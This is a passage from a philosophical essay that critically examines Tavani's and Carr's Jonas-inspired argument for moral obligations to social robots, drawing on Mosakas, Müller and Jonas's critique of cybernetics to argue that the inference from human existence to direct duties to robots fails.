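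Carr's argument needs the premise from Heidegger to be an identity claim, not just a general remark about how people live, and he does equate human existence with being-in-the-world. If two names refer to one thing, whatever is owed under one name is owed under the other. For example, if Maria Lopez is the mayor, a debt to the mayor is a debt to Maria Lopez. But step 1 is about people and step 2 is about their existence, so Carr needs a further premise to combine them, that an obligation to a person is also an obligation to that person's way of existing.

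Tavani's use of the plural only postpones the difficulty. "Human beings-in-the-world" are simply people, as Heidegger would describe them, so his first argument ends close to where it began. His second argument concludes that we have obligations to "being-in-the-technological-world", which is a way of existing. He therefore also needs the further premise, but in the second argument, whereas Carr needs it in the first.

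The word "now" makes step 4 a historical claim. It is believable as a description of modern life, and Jonas's remarks on the spread of the artificial support it. But if human existence only became technological at some point, then "being-in-the-world" and "being-in-the-technological-world" need not be the same thing. People's obligation to human existence would extend to the technological world only if that world belonged to human existence so closely that whatever people owe to human existence, they also owe to the technological world.

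Carr says that step 6 rests on "empirical observation and prediction", but he offers little empirical observation. Three of his four examples of social robots come from films, and the fourth is Cog, a research robot at MIT. He suggests that social robots may be the most significant place where digital and mechanical technology meet. Tavani writes that they have "already begun to play crucial roles" and expects the trend to continue.

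The premise is still plausible. Bang Chun-ja's doll plays a part in her day that no appliance does. The chapter *Social Robots and Society* describes social robots, especially humanlike ones, as potentially disruptive to society, partly because people respond to them as if they had human qualities. It treats whether robots can be moral patients as a separate question, on which researchers disagree. Separating the two seems right, because something can change how people live even if it cannot be wronged. The phrase "increasingly significant" is also weak, since something can become more significant every year and still not matter much.

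Both versions need an unstated principle to get from step 6 to step 7, namely that what people owe to the technological world, they also owe to its significant parts. Tavani needs a stronger form of this principle because his version includes the word "direct". Someone who smashes a violinist's only violin fails in a duty that concerns the violin but is owed to the violinist. Carr's conclusion could still hold if duties about robots were like this, and he says at the outset that robots might have moral status "directly or indirectly". Tavani rules out the indirect reading, so his version needs a direct duty to the technological world to produce a direct duty to the robot.

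### What Tavani thinks he gains

Tavani claims an advantage over Kant, and so over Gerdes, because his argument concludes that we have direct duties to robots, whereas Gerdes's duties concerning robots are really owed to human beings. This is a real advantage if the argument works, but it isn't a separate reason to believe that it does, because Tavani puts "direct" into the first premise and carries it through to the conclusion.

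Tavani points out that Jonas's ethics explicitly includes nonhuman things, whereas Gunkel has to stretch Levinas's "Other" to include them. An anonymous reviewer thought this comparison underestimated Gunkel, but Tavani maintained that Jonas supplies the "stronger and more elegant" argument.

Tavani is right that Jonas extends responsibility beyond human beings. But Jonas included the biosphere because human power threatens it and because living things have ends of their own. Robots, by contrast, enter Tavani's argument as things that add to human power. Jonas gives Tavani a precedent for adding to the list of ethical objects, but Tavani needs his own reason for adding robots.

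Tavani's complaint that utilitarian and virtue-based arguments overlook the robot itself fits some of the virtue-based ones well. *Sympathy for Dolores*, for example, openly denies that robots have any intrinsic moral dignity and grants them moral consideration because relationships with robots give people opportunities to cultivate virtues and vices.

It is less fair to utilitarianism. Bentham, whose argument about animals Tavani reports, was a utilitarian who counted an animal's pain for the animal's sake. A utilitarian would count a robot's pain in the same way if it had any. Utilitarians can withhold direct consideration from robots because they doubt whether anything can go well or badly for a robot, and Tavani's argument does nothing to remove that doubt.

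### Powers to act

Tavani says that a robot's standing depends on its coexistence with humans in the technological world, "independently of what those robots can do for humans". A reviewer observed that Coeckelbergh and other relational philosophers also discuss how people and robots exist together. Tavani replied that Jonas's framework differs by emphasizing how robots enhance people's ability to act, which can affect the future of humankind. So Tavani needs this enhanced ability to act, and not just coexistence, to distinguish his view from the relational account he has rejected.

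These powers are not quite the same as usefulness. Nuclear weapons, for example, gave people a new power to act that few would call a benefit. Tavani can say that he is asking how a robot changes what human beings are able to do, not the utilitarian question of whether it makes life better or worse. He writes that social robots "enhance and augment human nature" and do not merely serve as means to something people want.

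Still, the powers the robot supplies belong to people. If a robot deserves consideration because it supplies them, its standing depends on what it does for humans. Carr acknowledges this, writing that social robots have moral status "as technological enhancements of human power". In his account of Jonas, the link between power and benefit goes back to Francis Bacon, who held that knowledge is valuable so far as it improves human life. Technology is that kind of knowledge applied. Someone who starts from Bacon's view will find it hard to value the enhancement of human power without also valuing how it benefits people.

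Tavani might do better to argue that robots help make people who they are, instead of appealing to powers. A first language shapes the person who speaks it, even though nobody learns it as a tool for some purpose. This argument would be closer to Heidegger and depend less on usefulness. But Tavani would then have to show that social robots shape people nearly as deeply as a first language does, and he gives no example. His only illustration of technology's new reach is a person steering a military drone towards a target thousands of miles away, and his own definition of social robots excludes remote-controlled machines. Even if robots did shape people so deeply, this might only be a reason to take care of robots for those people's sake.

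Jonas himself did not think that the growth of human power enhanced human nature. He wrote in 1973 that it brought a contraction of man's "self-conception and being", because people came to value themselves mainly as makers of things. In his ethics, whoever holds a new power becomes responsible to those exposed to it. By that reasoning, a person who acquires a robot has to consider what it enables him to do to others. Whether he also has to consider the robot depends on whether he can do anything to it that matters for its own sake.

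## Where the argument is disputed

Kęstutis Mosakas's *On the moral status of social robots* (2021) is the most detailed published criticism of Tavani's argument. Mosakas examines approaches that would give robots moral consideration even if they are not conscious, and he rejects the argument from Jonas, the relational account and Floridi's ethics of information.

Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, mentions Tavani only in passing, once among writers who want people to consider seriously whether robots should have rights now, and once alongside the relational philosophers. The first description is fair except for the word "rights", which Tavani avoids. Müller avoids it too and uses "moral status", which he defines as belonging to every moral agent and every moral patient. Tavani thinks that some social robots can be moral patients.

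The comparison with the relational philosophers is less apt. Müller objects to inferring that something has moral status from feeling responsible for it, because he thinks this would make it impossible to be wrong about what has moral status. Tavani argues from the place robots have in human life, not from feelings of responsibility, and robots could have that place whatever anyone felt about them.

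### From a way of existing to the things in it

In the last step of his argument, Tavani infers an obligation to social robots from an obligation to being-in-the-technological-world, because robots are an increasingly significant part of that world. The same reasoning would imply that people have direct moral obligations to power grids, which are also an increasingly significant part of the technological world. Carr's wording, "significant and integral", suits power grids even better than robots, since hospitals and water pumps depend on the grid.

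Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion. An engineer who carelessly lets a grid fail may seriously wrong the people who lose their heating, but she doesn't wrong the grid. The premise about grids is at least as well supported as the premise about robots, and the reasoning is the same. So either the last step is invalid, or something is wrong with the earlier premises both versions share.

The argument seems to fail at its last step, which moves from a duty to a whole to a duty to its parts. A surgeon has a direct duty to her patient, and few things are more integral to a patient than his heart. Yet she owes the heart nothing, and if it is failing she may replace it for the patient's sake. Some duties to a whole do extend to its parts, as when a captain's duty to his crew includes a duty to each sailor. But the captain could wrong a sailor even if the sailor belonged to no crew.

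A follower of Heidegger could object that being-in-the-world is a single whole, and that treating it as a collection of parts misunderstands it. This objection doesn't help Tavani, because he needs to single out robots within that whole to derive an obligation to them.

Mosakas points out that the premise about human existence has to cover all human beings. If it covered only some, human existence would be possible without being-in-the-world, which the argument rules out. This creates a further difficulty for the last step, because most people who have ever lived had no social robot, and many today still don't. Social robots are therefore not part of human existence as such, even if some other technology is. Mosakas adds that many philosophers would reject Heidegger's account from the start and think of people as separate individuals, though he doesn't pursue that objection.

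Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk also see robots as bound up with human existence, but they conclude that robots are not the kind of thing that could have rights at all. Their 2020 paper, quoted in Mosakas's *Rights for Intelligent Robots?* (2024), describes robots as artefacts "emerging out of and mediating human being". They also conclude that the debate about robot rights concerns "first world problems" at the expense of more urgent ethical questions. Joshua Gellers, who has written a book on legal rights for robots, calls their position "logically flawed and deeply contradictory".

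Birhane and van Dijk can consistently place robots within human existence and deny them what human beings are owed, as the example of the heart shows. Their claim that robots *could not* have rights is more open to objection. A sign-language interpreter mediates between people and has rights, so a mediating role doesn't exclude rights. But the problem for Tavani's argument is that such a role doesn't confer rights either.

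### Stopping at social robots

The argument seems to extend moral consideration to many things besides power grids. Mosakas calls this overinclusion and thinks it is a worse problem for Tavani than for Floridi. Floridi extends moral concern very widely on purpose, hoping to avoid difficulties that standard theories have with computer ethics. Mosakas writes that for Tavani the result is "completely unintended and unwelcome" and brings no such benefit.

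Mosakas also discusses AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Thore Graepel, one of its creators, said during the match that the team had "no idea what moves it will come up with". Some of its successful strategies were new to human players and gave them ideas, and it was a significant piece of technology. But Tavani's definition of a social robot excludes AlphaGo because it has no body, and the three linked arguments include no reason why a body should matter. Carr likewise excludes software bots, assembly-line machines and robot vacuum cleaners at the outset, and he gives no reason for this in his seven steps.

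Müller uses pencils as a counterexample to the relational account. He likes nice pencils and expects other people to treat them with care. If feeling responsible for something gave it moral status, his pencils would have moral status, which he calls "pretty close to absurd". A version of the example works against Tavani without mentioning feelings. Writing has changed what people can do far more than robot seals have, and pencils helped make it cheap and portable. Tavani could answer that pencils are not an *increasingly* significant part of the technological world. But then social robots would lose their claim to consideration as soon as their importance stopped growing.

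Anonymous reviewers worried that Tavani's argument might cover anything in the technological world. He replied that it covers only "social robots that can also qualify as moral patients", but allowed that other artefacts might qualify some day on other grounds.

This reply excludes pencils and power grids, but it leaves unclear what the argument from Jonas contributes. The three linked arguments have no premise about moral patients. In his introduction, Tavani says that Jonas's framework will *show* that social robots can be moral patients. If the argument is meant to prove this, he can't assume it when deciding which things the argument applies to. If he has established it separately, by the analogy with animals that feel pain, social robots already deserve consideration and the argument from Jonas is unnecessary.

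Tavani could say that a robot must be a moral patient for anyone to owe it anything, and that its place in the human world then affects who owes it what, and how much. Similarly, anyone can wrong a child, but the child's parents owe it more than strangers do because of their relationship to it. This reply would suit Tavani's view that consideration comes in degrees, but he would have to give up the claim that a robot's place in the technological world is what makes it deserve consideration.

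Cappuccio and colleagues, whose argument from virtue was mentioned in the previous section, have a more principled reason for giving moral consideration to social robots but not to other artefacts. In their view, social robots tend to enter a relationship of "pseudo-recognition" with their users, in which the robots respond to people's gestures of recognition, unlike a pencil or a power grid. Tavani can't easily use this reason, since it depends on how people and robots relate and on what mistreating robots does to a person's character.

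The boundary between robots and softbots has also become harder to draw since 2018, because general-purpose language models can now control robots as well as hold conversations. Tavani would call such a model a softbot when it runs on a phone. If the same model spoke and moved through a humanoid body in someone's living room, the combination would fit his definition of a social robot.

It is then hard to say whether the body or the model would deserve consideration. The body could be switched to a different model, and one model could operate many bodies at once. Müller had already objected that AI systems often have no particular body, or any other identity, that could bear moral status. He conceded that physical robots are easier to tell apart than most AI systems, which gave Tavani a reason to begin with robots. That reason is weaker when the body can be separated so easily from the system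 that controls it.

### Direct duties and things that cannot be harmed

Even if Tavani could limit the argument to social robots, Mosakas would deny that anyone has *direct* duties to them. He defends a "consciousness criterion", which says that nothing has moral status unless it is phenomenally conscious, meaning it has experiences that feel like something. His reason is that an entity without consciousness can't have good or bad experiences. But he doesn't think consciousness alone is enough. He borrows the philosopher John Basl's example of a machine that experiences colours but prefers none of them. Changing the colour it sees, or switching it off, wouldn't wrong the machine, because neither is better or worse for it.

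Mosakas holds that a duty to something is direct only if the way people treat that thing matters to it. He draws on the philosopher Frances Kamm, who argues in *Intricate Ethics* that an embryo could matter in its own right even if surviving would not be good *for the embryo*, in which case nobody could save it for its own sake. Mosakas imagines an embryo that would develop into an extraordinary person. People might have a duty to preserve it, but that duty would not be direct.

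Tavani uses "direct" more loosely. He contrasts direct duties with those that Kant and Gerdes base on what people owe to themselves, and he seems to assume that a duty not owed to humans must be owed to the robot. But some duties may be owed to nobody. Suppose the last person on Earth is about to burn a Rembrandt for fun. Some people would say she ought not to, although nobody will ever miss the painting and it has no feelings. If social robots were like the painting, Tavani would be right that they count independently of what they do for humans, but he still wouldn't have shown that any duty is owed *to* them.

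In his later book, Mosakas accepts something close to this. He still holds that only conscious beings have moral status, but he now allows that other things can have intrinsic moral worth because of their relations to people, for example through their symbolic value. He thinks some robots could acquire such worth before any robot is conscious. This brings him nearer to Tavani's conclusion than he was in 2021, though he relies on the kind of relational reasoning that Tavani found inadequate.

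Müller offers a simpler explanation of why people should be careful with some objects. He argues that stepping on someone's teddy bear would be wrong because the *owner* has moral status and the bear matters to her. He calls this "derived moral status". On this view, anyone who smashed Bang Chun-ja's doll would wrong Bang, perhaps seriously, since it is her companion. Müller adds that stepping on one's own teddy bear may show a lack of self-respect. His account explains much of what disturbs people about cruelty to social robots, and it doesn't require the robot to have an inner life. Tavani would reject it, as he rejects Gerdes's view, because it holds that the duty is owed to a human being.

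Tavani can reply to Mosakas that the consciousness criterion is another property account, with the usual problem of determining which entities have the property. Mosakas accepts that no one can be certain which entities are conscious, but thinks some grounds for believing it are better than others. In his book he recommends judging the probability that an entity is conscious from both its internal structure and its behaviour. On that approach, the tears of David, Spielberg's artificial boy, would be some evidence of feeling, but how he was built would also count.

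A better reply is that the criterion excludes too much. Many environmentalists believe that people have direct duties to trees and ecosystems, though most don't think a forest is conscious. Anyone who agrees needs a less demanding condition, perhaps that things can go well or badly for an entity whether or not it feels anything. A tree meets this condition because it can flourish or sicken. A robot seal can work or break down, but working means doing what its makers and owners want. To show that robots meet even this weaker condition, Tavani would have to find something that is good for the robot itself. Jonas thought that machines could not have goals of their own.

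### What Jonas thought about machines

In the early 1950s, Jonas wrote a critique of cybernetics, the new science of self-regulating machines. Its founders believed that feedback, in which a system uses the results of its actions to correct what it does next, could explain purposeful behaviour in both animals and machines. Jonas objected that an animal acts because it needs something or because something concerns it, and that feedback explains neither need nor concern. Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, reconstructs his reasoning with the example of a torpedo. If a human pilot steers the torpedo towards a ship, the purpose is the pilot's. If the pilot is replaced with a device that detects the ship and adjusts the rudder, the torpedo still finds its target. But the device is just another mechanical part, and Jonas saw no reason to think that the torpedo as a whole, which is still carrying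 out somebody else's purpose, had acquired one of its own.

Jonas made a similar point about a medical case the cyberneticists had used. A patient with a certain kind of brain damage tries to drink, but his hand shakes more and more as the glass approaches his mouth, and the water spills. The cyberneticists compared him to a machine whose faulty feedback makes it swing back and forth past its target. For Jonas, the crucial difference was that the patient fails to do something he wants to do, whereas the machine misses a goal that people set for it.

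Jonas thought metabolism made living things different. Marcos (2023), in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, explains that an organism constantly replaces the matter it is made of while remaining the same organism. It doesn't depend on any particular matter, but it must keep taking in new matter or die. Jonas called this a "needful freedom", and he believed that even the simplest organism has an inside and an outside, and something at stake in what passes between them. For Jonas, metabolism therefore helps to identify the beings that act for their own purposes, as Hverven and Netland (2021) also argue in *Projection or encounter?* They add that he found it implausible, given evolution, that humans should be the only such beings.

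Jonas never applied these ideas to companion robots, but an objection to Tavani follows from them. A Paro that spends a year switched off in a cupboard is still a Paro and will work again when someone charges it, whereas a live seal can't stop living for a year and start again. Designers make some robots return to a charging dock when their batteries run low so that they will be ready for use, even though the behaviour looks a little like hunger. By Jonas's standards, Bang's doll has no more purpose of its own than the torpedo. If it doesn't remind her about her medicine, it lets her down, but it hasn't failed at any aim of its own.

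Jonas may have drawn the line between organisms and machines too sharply. Sachs agrees with him that the feedback in a guided missile doesn't explain biological purpose, but he thinks recent work in theoretical biology explains it better. That work describes an organism as a system whose parts help maintain one another, and so keep the whole going, while energy and matter flow through it. Sachs argues that such organisation can explain needful freedom in causal terms, which Jonas thought impossible. If so, a machine that continually rebuilt itself from what it took in might have needs. Such a machine would be very unlike a Paro, which depends on people to replace its worn parts.

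Tavani could reply that he borrows Jonas's ethical framework and need not accept everything else Jonas believed. He says he applies the framework only to robots and isn't defending it as a complete ethical theory. This is reasonable, since philosophers often use only part of a system, but the part he leaves out was supposed to support the part he takes. According to the Center for Humans and Nature essay, Jonas thought that modern science had made nature look like a mere play of mechanical forces, without purpose or value, and that this picture was the main obstacle to an adequate theory of ethical obligation. Without Jonas's belief that living things have ends of their own, Tavani has no way to tell which new things deserve moral consideration.

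Jonas's view of machines also weakens Tavani's objection that Gunkel has to stretch Levinas's ideas to include robots. Tavani has to stretch Jonas's too, arguably further, because Jonas had considered machines that appear purposeful and denied that they had purposes.

### Tools that act for themselves

Carr raises another difficulty, which he believes Jonas did not address. In *On What Grounds Might We Have Moral Obligations to Robots?*, he writes that Jonas's framework treats technology as a vast system of tools for improving human life, so social robots exist to "do our bidding". But engineers are designing social robots to make decisions without human interference, and Carr considers this autonomy a central requirement for moral status. The argument therefore seems to require robots to be both extensions of human power and independent of it.

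Carr distinguishes this from Jonas's own worry that technology might escape human control. Greenhouse gases could reach a level at which nobody could stop the planet from warming, but unlike social robots, they weren't designed to be independent. Carr also considers whether it helps that a robot's autonomy is limited. An autonomous military drone might choose among options within its mission, whereas a human operator could abandon the mission. He concludes that this limit narrows the conflict but doesn't resolve it.

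Something can serve a person and also act for itself, as a guide dog does. But people don't owe the dog consideration for its guiding, and it would deserve just as much if it had failed its training. Carr's argument instead bases a robot's moral status on how the robot enhances human power. The more independent a robot becomes, the harder it is to see its powers as enhancing anyone else's. A companion robot that refused, for reasons of its own, to fetch its owner's medicine would have a better claim to moral consideration than a Paro has, but that claim would not depend on its usefulness.
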